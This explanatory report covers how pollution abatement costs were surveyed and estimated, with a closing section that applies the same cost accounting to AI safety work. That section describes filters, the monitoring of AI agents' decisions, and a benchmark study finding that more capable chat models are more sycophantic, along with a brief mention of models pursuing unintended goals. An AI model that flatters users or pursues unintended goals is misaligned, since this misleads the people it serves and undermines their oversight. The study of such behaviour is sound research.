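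They think it much more likely that plants under-reported in 1999. The Census Bureau mailed the forms in September 2000, so respondents had to recall spending from up to 20 months earlier, after five years without a survey to keep records for. Respondents also had less guidance. Iovanna and colleagues report that EPA dropped its advice on estimating prevention costs at reviewers' insistence. The 1999 form asked for one operating cost figure for each kind of pollution, whereas the 1994 form had listed wages, energy, depreciation and so on, so managers may have overlooked costs such as electricity.

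#### Missing answers

The new box probably lowered the totals too. Suppose 100 plants each spend $1 million on prevention, and 20 of them struggle to work out the amount. If those 20 have to guess, some will guess too high and others too low, and the total may still be close to $100 million. If they tick the box instead and the Census Bureau counts them as zero, the total is $80 million.

In a follow-up survey, most respondents who had ticked the box said they had costs but had not estimated them. The Bureau filled in some missing operating costs using the average for similar plants, but it had no reliable way to do this for prevention, monitoring or capital expenditure. It therefore advised users to treat everything except operating costs as a lower bound. Its staff also did not enter zeros that plants had written on the form, so nobody could later distinguish a plant that spent nothing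 from one that skipped the question.

The way the Bureau handles blanks can change the data even when plants answer as before. Streitwieser (1995), in *Evaluation and Use of the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures Survey*, found that the share of blank entries in the data files rose from 28.8% in 1984–86 to 57.2% in 1988–92. Streitwieser attributes the rise to the Bureau, which in 1988 stopped filling in blanks on otherwise completed forms. Iovanna and colleagues cite the same figures as a sign that blanks were becoming a more serious problem, but plants may have left just as many questions unanswered before 1988.

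New questions caused particular trouble. Streitwieser found that the Bureau had to fill in many of the amounts for items introduced in 1992, but far fewer a year later. Respondents may have become used to the questions, although more of them left these items blank in the second year. In 1999 almost the whole form was new, and the survey was not repeated the following year.

#### Editing and double counting

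The Bureau's checks for 1999 also pushed the totals down. Its staff looked for figures that were too high, such as amounts entered in dollars when the form asked for thousands. A $500,000 cost entered that way would count as $500 million. But they did not look for implausibly low figures, because they had no recent data on what was normal for each industry.

Double counting raised the 1999 total. The follow-up survey showed that a fair number of plants had entered disposal and recycling both under their own headings and under solid waste abatement, and some had reported prevention twice. Staff removed only the obvious cases, so the total still counts some spending twice. This makes the 27% fall harder to explain as a real change.

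Even the position of a question seems to have affected reported spending. The question on "multimedia" pollution, which affects more than one of air, water and land, moved from the last page of the 1994 form to the second page of the 1999 form. Becker and Shadbegian report that spending on it rose by 327% relative to value added, but their dollar figures, $84 million for 1994 and $344 million for 1999, imply a rise of about 220%. Either increase is far too large to reflect a change in pollution control alone.

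Under-reporting was probably the main cause of the fall, but nobody has measured how much each weakness contributed. The increases at steel mills and perhaps pulp mills show that plants did not all under-report by the same proportion, so dividing the 1999 figures by 0.73 would not correct them.

### The 2004 pilot

In July 2005, the Census Bureau mailed a pilot of the redesigned survey to 2,051 plants, mostly in heavily polluting industries, asking about their spending in 2004. The pilot's definitions were again close to those of 1994, so Becker and Shadbegian could compare the first 1,217 responses with that year's figures.

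Few plants skipped the main questions this time, and only about 1% gave no answer for total operating costs. But relative to the value of goods shipped, abatement operating costs had fallen in all 15 of the industries with the highest operating costs in 1994, and capital expenditure had fallen in 13 of them. In most of these industries the median plant was even further below the 1994 level, so a few very low answers don't explain the declines.

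The two samples contained different plants, which might have explained the gap. Becker and Shadbegian therefore matched the answers from 444 plants to those the same plants had given ten years earlier.

| Type of cost | Average change after inflation | Average change relative to shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Total operating costs, without depreciation | −21% | −11% |
| Wages | +28% | +35% |
| Energy | +30% | +34% |
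| Materials and supplies | −26% | −19% |
| Contract work and services | −46% | −38% |
| Air pollution | +14% | +19% |
| Water pollution | −49% | −40% |
| Solid waste | −48% | −35% |

These percentages need care. For each plant, Becker and Shadbegian divided the change by the average of the two years' figures:

change = (2004 spending − 1994 spending) ÷ half of (2004 spending + 1994 spending)

Dividing the change in a plant's spending by the average of its spending in the two years makes it possible to include a plant that went from zero to some spending, for which an ordinary percentage change would be infinite. It also makes large falls look larger. A plant that cut its costs from $100,000 to $50,000 has a change of −67% instead of −50%.

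They then averaged the percentage changes across plants, so a small plant counted as much as a large one. If the sample contained only that small plant and another whose costs rose from $10 million to $11 million, the average change would be −29%, although their combined spending rose by 9%. The 21% fall describes a typical plant, not the combined spending of the 444 plants.

#### Why they suspected the form

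Becker and Shadbegian were suspicious because spending had fallen unevenly, with the steepest drops in water and solid waste and in the contract work that mostly deals with them. The 1994 form had a separate question for payments to governments, where plants reported about $1.6 billion, almost 9% of operating costs for air, water and solid waste. In the pilot, plants had to remember to include these payments under contract work.

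Some of this could be because plants stopped using contractors and gave the work to their own staff, which would raise reported wages and lower reported contract costs. But that would not explain why spending on water and solid waste fell by almost half while spending on air pollution rose.

Becker and Shadbegian closely compared the 1994 and 2004 forms and found many places where the newer wording was less clear. They did not prove that the wording caused the drop. Proving that would have required some plants to answer the 1994 questions in the 2004 survey.

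#### The cues added for 2005

They recommended extensive changes, which EPA made before the full survey for 2005. EPA added short notes to the form reminding plants to include incremental costs, and page references for the definitions. The headings for materials and contract work now listed what belonged there. EPA also expanded the instruction booklet with lists of what to include and leave out for each type of cost, and more worked examples.

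EPA also asked for each plant's total capital expenditure so that Census Bureau staff could spot abatement figures larger than the total. Plants that believed they had no environmental spending now had to report their employment, shipments and total capital expenditure before skipping the rest of the questionnaire.

Every plant in the 2005 survey received the new form, so the results cannot be used to measure how much the cues added, but they allow a rough check on the long-term trend. According to Census Bureau figures, operating costs for air, water and solid waste fell from 0.56% of shipments in 1993 to 0.44% in 2005, a drop of 22%. If the decline had been steady, it would have reached about 12% by 1999, less than half the 27% fall that Becker and Shadbegian calculated.

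This suggests that part of the 1999 fall was real and that the form accounted for much of the rest. The check is crude because it leaves out capital expenditure and uses shipments instead of value added. High oil prices had inflated the value of refineries' shipments by 2005, which exaggerates the decline. However, the 2005 figure includes employee benefits that plants did not previously have to report, which makes the decline look smaller.

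### Rules for comparing two years

Anyone comparing two years of PACE data, or of any similar survey, can avoid the worst mistakes by following a few rules.

1. Compare the questions and instructions before the totals. An annual series can change too. Plants left out testing and monitoring until 1992 and permits until 1993, although the survey kept its name throughout.
2. Build the total from items that both surveys covered. If one form merged capital and operating costs, merge them for the other year as well. Remove industries, plant sizes and types of cost that appear in only one year.
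3. Where an item cannot be matched, calculate the highest and lowest values it could have. If prevention falls even at the highest value, the direction is secure although the amount is not.
4. Report the change in dollars, after inflation and relative to output. A fall of 5.5% and a fall of 27% can describe the same spending.
5. Find out what happened to blanks, and separate the number of plants reporting a cost from the average amount they report. If 80 plants report $1 million each in one year and only 60 do so in the next, the total falls by 25% although no reporting plant has changed its spending.
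6. Follow the same plants where possible, and look at each type of cost. If the largest drops are in the items whose wording changed, suspect the wording first.
7. When changing a form, send the old and new versions to two randomly chosen groups of plants in the same year. If the new version produces totals 15% lower, users can adjust for that in later comparisons. The Census Bureau did not do this in 1999 or in the 2004 pilot, so Becker and Shadbegian had to infer the effect of the wording afterward.

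## Testing reported spending against plants' total costs and output

The PACE survey would miss some costs of pollution control even if every plant filled in the form correctly. For example, a mill that slows production to stay within a discharge limit loses sales, but the form doesn't cover lost sales. Economists have looked for such costs by measuring how a plant's total costs change when its reported abatement spending changes. Their estimates for the most heavily polluting industries range from 38 cents to more than $10 in total costs for each reported dollar.

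### The one-dollar test

Suppose a paper mill has total costs of $102 million a year and reports $2 million of this as pollution abatement. A stricter rule takes effect, and the mill reports $3 million the next year. Its output stays the same, as do the prices it pays for labor, energy and materials. The test is a division:

coefficient = change in total costs ÷ change in reported abatement spending

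| Total costs after the rule | Coefficient | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| $103.0 million | 1.0 | A reported dollar costs the mill a dollar |
| $104.5 million | 2.5 | The rule also caused $1.5 million of costs that the mill did not report |
| $102.4 million | 0.4 | Abatement saved $0.6 million elsewhere, or the mill overstated its spending |

Real plants rarely hold output and prices constant, so researchers use data from many plants to estimate a cost function, a formula that predicts a plant's costs from its output and input prices. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, add reported abatement to such a formula. In simplified form:

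log(production costs) = level predicted from output, prices, year and plant + α × (reported abatement ÷ production costs)

Production costs here exclude reported abatement. If α is zero, an extra dollar of reported abatement leaves production costs unchanged, so total costs rise by $1. The coefficient on total costs is therefore about 1 + α.

Other researchers test reported spending using productivity, or output per unit of input. A plant that devotes 2% of its labor, equipment and materials to abatement should have about 2% lower measured productivity, because those inputs make nothing it can sell. A larger drop suggests that abatement has costs beyond the reported spending.

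Hidden costs can arise when pollution rules make a plant less flexible, displace other investments, or discourage a company from replacing old equipment because new equipment faces stricter standards. A plant can also have savings that it does not report. Morgenstern and colleagues point out that a plant that has to stop production to install abatement equipment can carry out other projects during the same shutdown. The coefficient measures only the net effect of these hidden costs and savings.

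### How reporting errors change the coefficient

If every plant leaves out the same share of its abatement costs, the coefficient rises. Shadbegian and Gray (2003), in *Pollution Abatement Expenditures and Plant-Level Productivity*, give an example in which half the plants spend 1% of their inputs on abatement and half spend 3%. Productivity is 2 percentage points lower in the second group. If all the plants report only half their spending, the reported shares are 0.5% and 1.5%, a difference of 1 point. The coefficient is therefore 2 instead of 1, even though abatement has no effect beyond its true cost.

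A coefficient of 2 can thus mean that plants overlooked half their abatement costs or that abatement disrupted production. Shadbegian and Gray consider the distinction partly one of terminology, since lost output could itself count as an abatement cost. But it matters for redesigning the survey, because better instructions could help managers remember the electricity for a fan but would not capture lost output unless the form included a question about it.

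Random errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a mill's true abatement spending stays at $2 million, but its manager guesses $1.5 million one year and $2.5 million the next. Reported spending rises by $1 million while total costs stay the same, so the coefficient is zero. Real data contain both true changes and random errors, and the errors pull the coefficient toward zero.

Plants can also lower the coefficient by counting production equipment as abatement. If a plant counts the whole $40 million furnace from the earlier example as abatement, it reports $2 million of depreciation a year. The cleaner features account for only $300,000 of that, so the coefficient is 0.15.

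### Large hidden costs at steel mills

Joshi, Krishnan and Lave found the largest hidden costs in any of the main polluting industries. According to the abstract of *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, their 2001 journal article on 55 US steel mills, total costs rise by $10 to $11 for each extra dollar of reported spending.

*Do Traditional Accounting Systems “Hide” Costs?* (Joshi and Krishnan, 2014) gives worked figures for two kinds of steel mill. An integrated mill, which makes steel from iron ore, has costs of $360 a ton and reports $12 of this as environmental operating costs. If a stricter rule raises the reported amount by $1, total costs rise by $9.23. A mini-mill, which melts scrap, has costs of $340 a ton and reports $9 of this as environmental operating costs. For the same $1 increase, its total costs rise by $10.68.

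At the integrated mill, the hidden $8.23 consists of $3.33 in labor, $3.01 in materials, $0.95 in energy and $0.94 in capital. Regulation led mills, for example, to replace sintered ore with iron ore pellets and some of their coke or coal with natural gas. Mills recorded these purchases as ordinary materials and fuel. The PACE survey's incremental cost rule required them to report at least some of this spending, so the hidden costs may reflect poor reporting as well as costs outside the survey's scope.

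The estimates apply only to an additional dollar of reported spending. If every reported dollar at the integrated mill came with $8.23 of hidden costs, environmental rules would account for $111 of the $360 it costs to make a ton of steel.

Even as estimates for one more dollar, the figures depend heavily on the form of the model. Joshi and Krishnan estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in total costs for each 1% change in reported spending, and convert it to dollars:

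dollar effect = elasticity × total costs ÷ reported spending

Their figures for the integrated mill imply an elasticity of about 0.31. With the same elasticity, a mill that reported only $1.20 a ton would have a dollar effect of about $92. Morgenstern and colleagues find this pattern implausible because it implies that the plants that report the least have the largest hidden costs per dollar. Within one industry, the ratio of production costs to reported spending can vary by a factor of 10,000.

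### Lost productivity and displaced investment

Studies of productivity also found hidden costs, though smaller ones. Using data from 1979 to 1990, Gray and Shadbegian's *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation, and Plant-Level Productivity* (1995) found that an extra dollar of abatement costs was associated with a productivity loss worth $1.74 at paper mills, $1.35 at oil refineries and $3.28 at steel mills.

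In 2003, Shadbegian and Gray studied the same industries and years with a different statistical model. Their estimates were $3.11 for 68 paper mills, $1.80 for 55 refineries and $5.98 for 27 steel mills. These are 33% to 82% higher than the 1995 figures, so the choice of model and sample greatly affects the estimates even when the same researchers study the same period.

One possible hidden cost is investment that a plant gives up to pay for abatement. *Environmental Regulation, Investment Timing, and Technology Choice* (Gray and Shadbegian, 1997) examined annual investment at 116 paper mills. A mill that spent $1 million more on abatement equipment spent about $1 million less on productive equipment. The abstract of the published version attributes this both to abatement displacing other investment within a mill and to companies moving investment to mills that faced weaker requirements.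 In the second case, the industry loses less than the strictly regulated mill does, because another mill gains the equipment.

Displaced investment alone is unlikely to explain coefficients of 3 or more. Suppose $1 million of abatement equipment displaces a $1 million project that would have saved $150,000 a year for 15 years. At a 10% interest rate, those savings are worth $1.14 million today. Abatement therefore costs the company $1.14 million for every $1 million it reports, which gives a coefficient of 1.14. For the coefficient to reach 3, the displaced project's savings would have to be worth three times what the project cost.

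Gray and Shadbegian also found that mills tended to make abatement and production investments in the same years, probably because shutting down a paper mill for renovation is expensive. This fits the idea that abatement projects make other projects cheaper by sharing a shutdown with them.

### Comparing plants with one another or with themselves

Some apparent hidden costs may come from differences between plants that have nothing to do with regulation. Suppose a modern mill has total costs of $100 million and reports $2 million of abatement spending. An older mill with the same output has total costs of $106 million and reports $4 million. Comparing the two gives a coefficient of 3, because $6 million of extra cost goes with $2 million of extra abatement spending. But if outdated machinery accounts for $4 million of the older mill's extra cost, each additional dollar of reported abatement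 spending adds only one dollar to total costs.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using a fixed-effects model, which compares each plant with itself over time and so removes lasting differences between plants, such as location. A pooled model uses both changes within plants over time and differences between plants.

Morgenstern and colleagues estimated both models on the same PACE and census data. The table shows the estimates from their August 1999 revision of the increase in total costs per reported dollar, with standard errors in parentheses.

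| Industry | Fixed effects | Pooled | Share of the four industries' reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper | $0.38 (0.27) | $0.92 (0.25) | 16% |
| Plastics | $1.38 (0.70) | $0.87 (0.57) | 11% |
| Petroleum | $1.59 (0.59) | $2.56 (0.55) | 53% |
| Steel | $0.93 (0.47) | $2.98 (0.39) | 20% |
| Average, weighted by precision | $0.73 (0.21) | $1.57 (0.19) | 100% |

They prefer the fixed-effects results and conclude that there is no evidence that reported spending understates abatement costs and some evidence that it overstates them. Only the paper industry's fixed-effects figure differs significantly from $1. For petroleum, the 95% confidence interval runs from $0.43 to $2.75, which allows for considerable savings or large hidden costs.

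The $0.73 average depends heavily on the weighting. More precise estimates count for more, so pulp and paper gets 59% of the weight and petroleum only 12%. Weighting the same four estimates by reported spending instead gives about $1.24, with a standard error of about $0.34. This figure is a better guide to total spending in the four industries, and it is also statistically indistinguishable from $1.

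The estimated average also changed between versions of the study. *Are We Overstating the Economic Costs of Environmental Protection?* (1997), which covered more than 800 plants in eleven industries from 1979 to 1991, gave a preferred estimate of 13 cents per reported dollar, with a standard error of 61 cents. The 1998 version gave 82 cents, with a standard error of 42 cents. The abstract of the published article (2001) gives no average but reports significant overstatement in one industry and no significant difference in three others.

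The 1999 revision also covers seven industries with lower abatement spending, where the results are erratic. The fixed-effects estimates include about $17 per reported dollar for semiconductors and $21 for motor vehicles. The researchers suspect their model does not suit these industries. For semiconductors, it implies that plants use more labor when wages rise.

#### Random errors within plants

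Abatement spending and production costs vary much less within one plant over time than between plants, so when a plant is compared with itself, a manager's changing guesses can make up a larger part of the variation. The data also limit long comparisons. Streitwieser found that only 1,734 plants could be followed in both the PACE and production files through 1979–93, and these were probably mostly large plants.

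Random errors in reported abatement spending may push α toward −1. The census files do not divide a plant's inputs between production and abatement, so production costs are presumably total costs minus reported abatement. If a manager reports $1 too much abatement, measured production costs fall by $1, which looks like a saving. Morgenstern and colleagues argue instead that random errors would pull α toward zero, so the true overstatement at paper mills would be even larger than they found.

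Comparisons of observations further apart in time, which should reduce the effect of random errors, gave similar but much less precise results. Random errors may therefore explain part of the low estimate for paper, but there is no clear evidence that they do.

### Refineries that became more productive

Berman and Bui (1998), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, compared oil refineries in the Los Angeles area, which faced unusually strict local air rules, with refineries elsewhere. This let them avoid using reported spending to explain productivity. They identified 11 local regulations and recorded when each took effect or became stricter. In the May 1999 version of the study, complying with a new regulation led to about $3 million of abatement investment per refinery, and complying with a tightened one led to about $5 million.

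Refineries in the Los Angeles area reported abatement spending of roughly 2% of output. If that spending produced nothing useful, their productivity should have fallen by about 2 points relative to other refineries. Instead, their productivity index rose from 1.07 to 1.10 between 1987 and 1992 while the national index fell from 1.14 to 1.12, a relative gain of 5 points.

The standard error of this gain is 7 points, so the data are also consistent with the expected 2-point loss. Berman and Bui respond that they found the same gain for 1982–92, when their data covered nearly every refinery, so sampling error was not an issue. The gain was therefore real, but something other than regulation could have caused it, because the comparison involves only a small group of refineries in one area.

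Interviews with managers and engineers support the view that regulation contributed. They described redesigning production to meet the rules, for example by generating electricity from waste gases. However, the two refineries that Berman and Bui visited had switched to more expensive crude oil to reduce emissions and had not reported the extra cost. A plant can therefore have both unreported costs and unreported savings.

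Refineries elsewhere did not adopt the new processes, which is puzzling if the processes were profitable. Berman and Bui suggest that the companies running them were waiting to see whether the technology worked and whether their own regulators would require it. Waiting could make sense because a process that is profitable on average can still be too risky to try first.

### Why the estimates disagree

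The table gives the estimated cost of an extra reported dollar in the three industries that researchers studied most.

| Study | Paper | Oil | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Shadbegian, 1995, between plants | $1.74 | $1.35 | $3.28 |
| Shadbegian and Gray, 2003 | $3.11 | $1.80 | $5.98 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues, 1999, pooled | $0.92 | $2.56 | $2.98 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues, 1999, fixed effects | $0.38 | $1.59 | $0.93 |
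| Joshi and Krishnan, 2014 | – | – | $9.23 and $10.68 |

Estimates for steel alone range from $0.93 to $10.68, so differences between industries cannot explain most of the disagreement. The type of comparison matters more. Moving from fixed effects to the pooled model raises Morgenstern and colleagues' steel estimate to $2.98, close to the $3.28 that Gray and Shadbegian found by comparing plants with one another. The elasticity in Joshi and Krishnan's model may explain much of the remaining gap.

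The true figure is probably between $0.93 and $2.98 if old or badly run mills bias the pooled steel estimate upward and random errors bias the fixed-effects estimate downward. This range is wide, but it makes hidden costs of $8 or more per reported dollar unlikely.

Hidden costs can also differ between plants in the same industry. In Gray and Shadbegian's *Plant Vintage, Technology, and Environmental Regulation*, a study of 116 paper mills, the link between abatement costs and low productivity came almost entirely from mills that made their own pulp. A sample with more of these mills would probably show higher hidden costs.

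Process changes can push the coefficient in either direction. Shadbegian and Gray found that plants relying on process changes were more productive than those relying on end-of-pipe controls, but lost more productivity per dollar of reported operating costs. They suggest that the survey may have missed more of the running costs at plants that rely on process changes. Suppose two plants each spend $1 million a year on running abatement. One operates a scrubber and reports $900,000, while the other operates a cleaner process and reports $300,000. Dividing actual by reported spending gives coefficients of about 1.1 and 3.3.

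A redesigned process can also save fuel or materials, as it did at the Los Angeles refineries, and these savings lower the coefficient. Cost offsets on the PACE form should have captured some of these savings, but subtracting the reported offsets barely changed the results in Morgenstern and colleagues' 1997 version. The offsets may have been too small to matter, or plants may have measured them badly.

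### Inferring abatement costs without asking plants

Some researchers infer the cost of abatement from what plants produce instead of using reported spending. Färe and colleagues call this a "revealed" cost, in contrast to the "stated" cost in a survey. They estimate how much more a power plant could produce if it were free to pollute.

Suppose a plant generates 950,000 megawatt-hours a year. The best plants with the same inputs and emissions generate 980,000, and the plant could generate 1,000,000 if it did not have to limit its emissions. The estimated abatement cost is the value of the 20,000 megawatt-hours between those last two figures, or $800,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. The method treats the 30,000 megawatt-hour gap between the plant and the best plants as ordinary inefficiency. If regulation caused some of that inefficiency, for instance by making the plant harder to run, the estimate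 is too low.

Greenstone, List and Syverson used a broader method in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2012), relating productivity to air quality rules across almost 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993. Among polluting plants that stayed in business, stricter rules were associated with a 2.6% fall in productivity. Correcting for price changes and plant closures raised the estimated loss to 4.8%, or roughly $21 billion a year.

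For comparison, manufacturers reported about $10.4 billion of capital and operating spending on air pollution in 1994, according to Census Bureau figures that Berman and Bui reproduce. The two totals cover different years and may use different prices, but the gap suggests that reported spending missed substantial costs. The study also found that carbon monoxide rules appeared to raise productivity, especially at refineries, which is consistent with the Los Angeles results.

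Researchers using these methods have to find plants that show what would have happened without the rule, rather than ask a manager to imagine what the plant would otherwise have bought.

### Sources of cost estimates since the survey ended

PACE data end in 2005, so economists who need later figures have to infer abatement costs or reconstruct them for individual rules. *Environmental Regulations and Technological Change* (Belova, Casey and colleagues, 2020) presents a model for estimating changes in paper mills' abatement costs without data on their emissions or the inputs they use for abatement. Three of its five authors had worked on the survey's redesign or on earlier alternatives to it.

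EPA's engineering estimates are available for individual rules, but the agency makes them before plants comply. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Cost Estimates of the Cluster Rule* compares such forecasts with later costs for two sets of rules on paper mills. EPA had overestimated capital costs by 30% to 100% for the first set and by 25% for the second. Its forecast of annual costs for the second set was at least three times the actual costs. Mills had used cleaner technology and more flexible ways to comply than EPA expected.

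*New article by Benini and Enstad* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics, summarizes a study that also infers costs from production data, using 143 steel mills in 50 countries from 2019 to 2023. Benini and Enstad estimated the value of the output a mill would give up to emit one ton less of greenhouse gases. This cost was as high as $13.40 a ton for efficient mills with electric furnaces, while many inefficient mills in developing countries could cut emissions very cheaply. The estimates are much more recent than anything in PACE, but they cover only greenhouse gases and do not show what any mill spent on abatement.

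## Which AI safety work can be counted separately from capability development

AI safety spending, like the pollution abatement spending in the PACE survey, can be separable from production or built into it. Separable AI safety work has its own staff, systems or invoices, and a developer could remove it without changing the model. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is separable, as a scrubber is. Built-in AI safety work happens through the same training, data or research that makes a model more capable or useful, so its cost is as hard to isolate as the environmental part of the cost of a cleaner furnace.

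### Six kinds of safety work

The table starts with the work that is easiest to count separately.

| Kind of work | What it involves | Separable? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Almost entirely |
| Monitoring for misuse | Software and reviewers look for harmful activity | Almost entirely |
| Pre-release testing | Testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior in a new model | Mostly |
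| Interpretability research | Researchers study a model's inner workings to learn why it behaves as it does | Partly |
| Filtering of training data | The developer removes dangerous material before the model learns from it | Partly |
| Training on human or written feedback | The developer rewards answers that people prefer or that follow written rules | Hardly at all |

A developer can switch filters off without changing the model. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). This was a safety failure, but it also shows that the filters were a separate system with its own cost.

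Monitoring also creates its own workload, which a developer can count in computing time and reviewers' hours. Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic released in September 2026, one system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 to human reviewers. Monitoring customers for misuse also takes computing time and reviewers' hours.

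Pre-release tests have their own staff and computing time, but their results can serve both safety and capability development. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems also measures how well it programs. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra did so well in internal tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The people developing the model's programming skills would have wanted that result too.

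A developer can add up what it spends on pay and computing for interpretability researchers. The total may not all be a safety cost, because learning why a model makes mistakes can help engineers build a better one.

Some experts classify filtering training data as safety work, and others classify it as capability work. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the research organization GovAI, lists it as a safeguard. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that developers disclose how they use their computing power, lists it among typical capability activities. Both classifications are reasonable because a developer may remove badly written web pages and instructions for making pathogens in a single pass.

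### Feedback training makes models safer and more useful at once

In the version of feedback training that OpenAI used in 2022, people first wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained a model to imitate those answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model until its answers scored well with the second model. This last step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers can also replace some of the human rankings by having an AI judge answers against written rules.

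Suppose someone asks the model how to treat a burn. The people ranking its answers put a clear, correct answer above a vague one, and both above a harmful one. Their ranking does not record how much of the preference was about safety rather than usefulness. Training then uses a single score for both, so none of the computing cost can be assigned to safety alone.

OpenAI presented this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The resulting models, called InstructGPT, followed instructions better than GPT-3, the model they started from, and were less likely to produce false or toxic text. The paper compares the computing used for the new training with that used for GPT-3, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations per second.

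| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating the written answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning from the rankings | 60 | 1.6% |

The figures cover training runs for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). They leave out experimental runs and the cost of collecting the answers and rankings. The paper describes the total including those items only as "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. Outsiders had no records to check any of this against.

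Exact figures would still give only the cost of the whole activity. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pay for it. According to the paper, spending more on this training was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done. A company that cared nothing about safety might therefore have paid for most or all of the same training, so the safety cost could be close to zero under the PACE survey's incremental cost rule.

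How anyone divided the cost hardly mattered in 2022, because the two training runs together used less than 2% as much computing as the original training. That ratio is a poor guide to current budgets because developers now use reinforcement learning for much more than matching people's preferences. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Constantin reports that OpenAI slowed the work to meet "alignment, security and monitoring standards" for the capabilities it expected. So OpenAI was treating reinforcement learning both as a source of new abilities and as something that had to meet safety standards.

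AI developers have also described safety and capability work as connected. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". Anthropic's 2026 figures for safety research exclude work that also advances capabilities.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

If more capable models were automatically safer, a developer could report progress on safety without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

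They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of results that varied most between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order). They repeated the comparison using the amount of computing used to train each model in place of the capability score, for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it.

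| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |
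| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Higher scores mean safer behavior on every benchmark, so the more capable models were more sycophantic. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, several safety benchmarks measured much the same thing as a capability test.

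Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, including negative ones, because a developer cannot improve those scores just by building a more capable model. Work to improve scores with strongly negative correlations is more likely to have an identifiable cost than work on scores with correlations near zero. More capable models tend to be more sycophantic, for example, so a developer has to work against that trend to reduce sycophancy.

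Whether calibration work can be counted separately from capability development can depend on the measure used. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Results on one measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while results on another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%, because the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A developer using the Brier score could therefore report better calibration when its model had only become more accurate.

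#### Objections to the study

Defenders of alignment research argue that a model's abilities and goals are separate, so in an unfamiliar situation it might keep its skills but pursue something its developers did not intend. Ren and colleagues reply that if such dangers persist as models improve, the existing alignment benchmarks do not measure them. Both sides can be right, because the high correlations are strong evidence about those benchmarks but much weaker evidence about safety itself.

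A high correlation could also arise because the developers with the most computing power do the most safety training. Their models would then lead both rankings even if capability did nothing for safety. Results for base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, suggest that this is not the full explanation. Among base models, TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% with capability, and MT-Bench had one of 64.2%. The correlation for sycophancy was also similar, at −65.6%, so feedback training cannot be the only cause of sycophancy.

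The sample included only 26 chat models. If they were an independent random sample, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 68%. Several came from the same model families, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have changed how they train against faults such as sycophancy.

The study compares scores rather than spending, which is its main limitation for cost accounting. A model's truthfulness score may rise by 10 points because of a larger training run, a dedicated safety project or both. To find the safety project's contribution, a developer would have to train an equally capable model without it, much as a plant would have to price the furnace it did not buy.

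### Safety work with a measurable cost

The clearest cost figure is for OpenAI's monitoring system for its riskiest work. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the covered work uses, and said it would not bill customers for the extra computing. The effect on OpenAI's whole computing budget depends on how much work the system covers. If it covers a tenth of the company's computing, the overhead is 2% of the total.

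The cost of the two-week training pause is harder to estimate. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, but it ran smaller jobs and evaluations. Idle machines therefore cost it less than a full two-week shutdown would have, but the total also includes the cost of any delay to new models.

Delay was also a cost at Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled from China. Like a mill that slows production to stay within a discharge limit, Anthropic gave up sales, and the loss would not appear as spending. Its size depends on how many customers would have paid and how many bought later. Outsiders can confirm the release date but not the sales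 that an earlier release would have brought.

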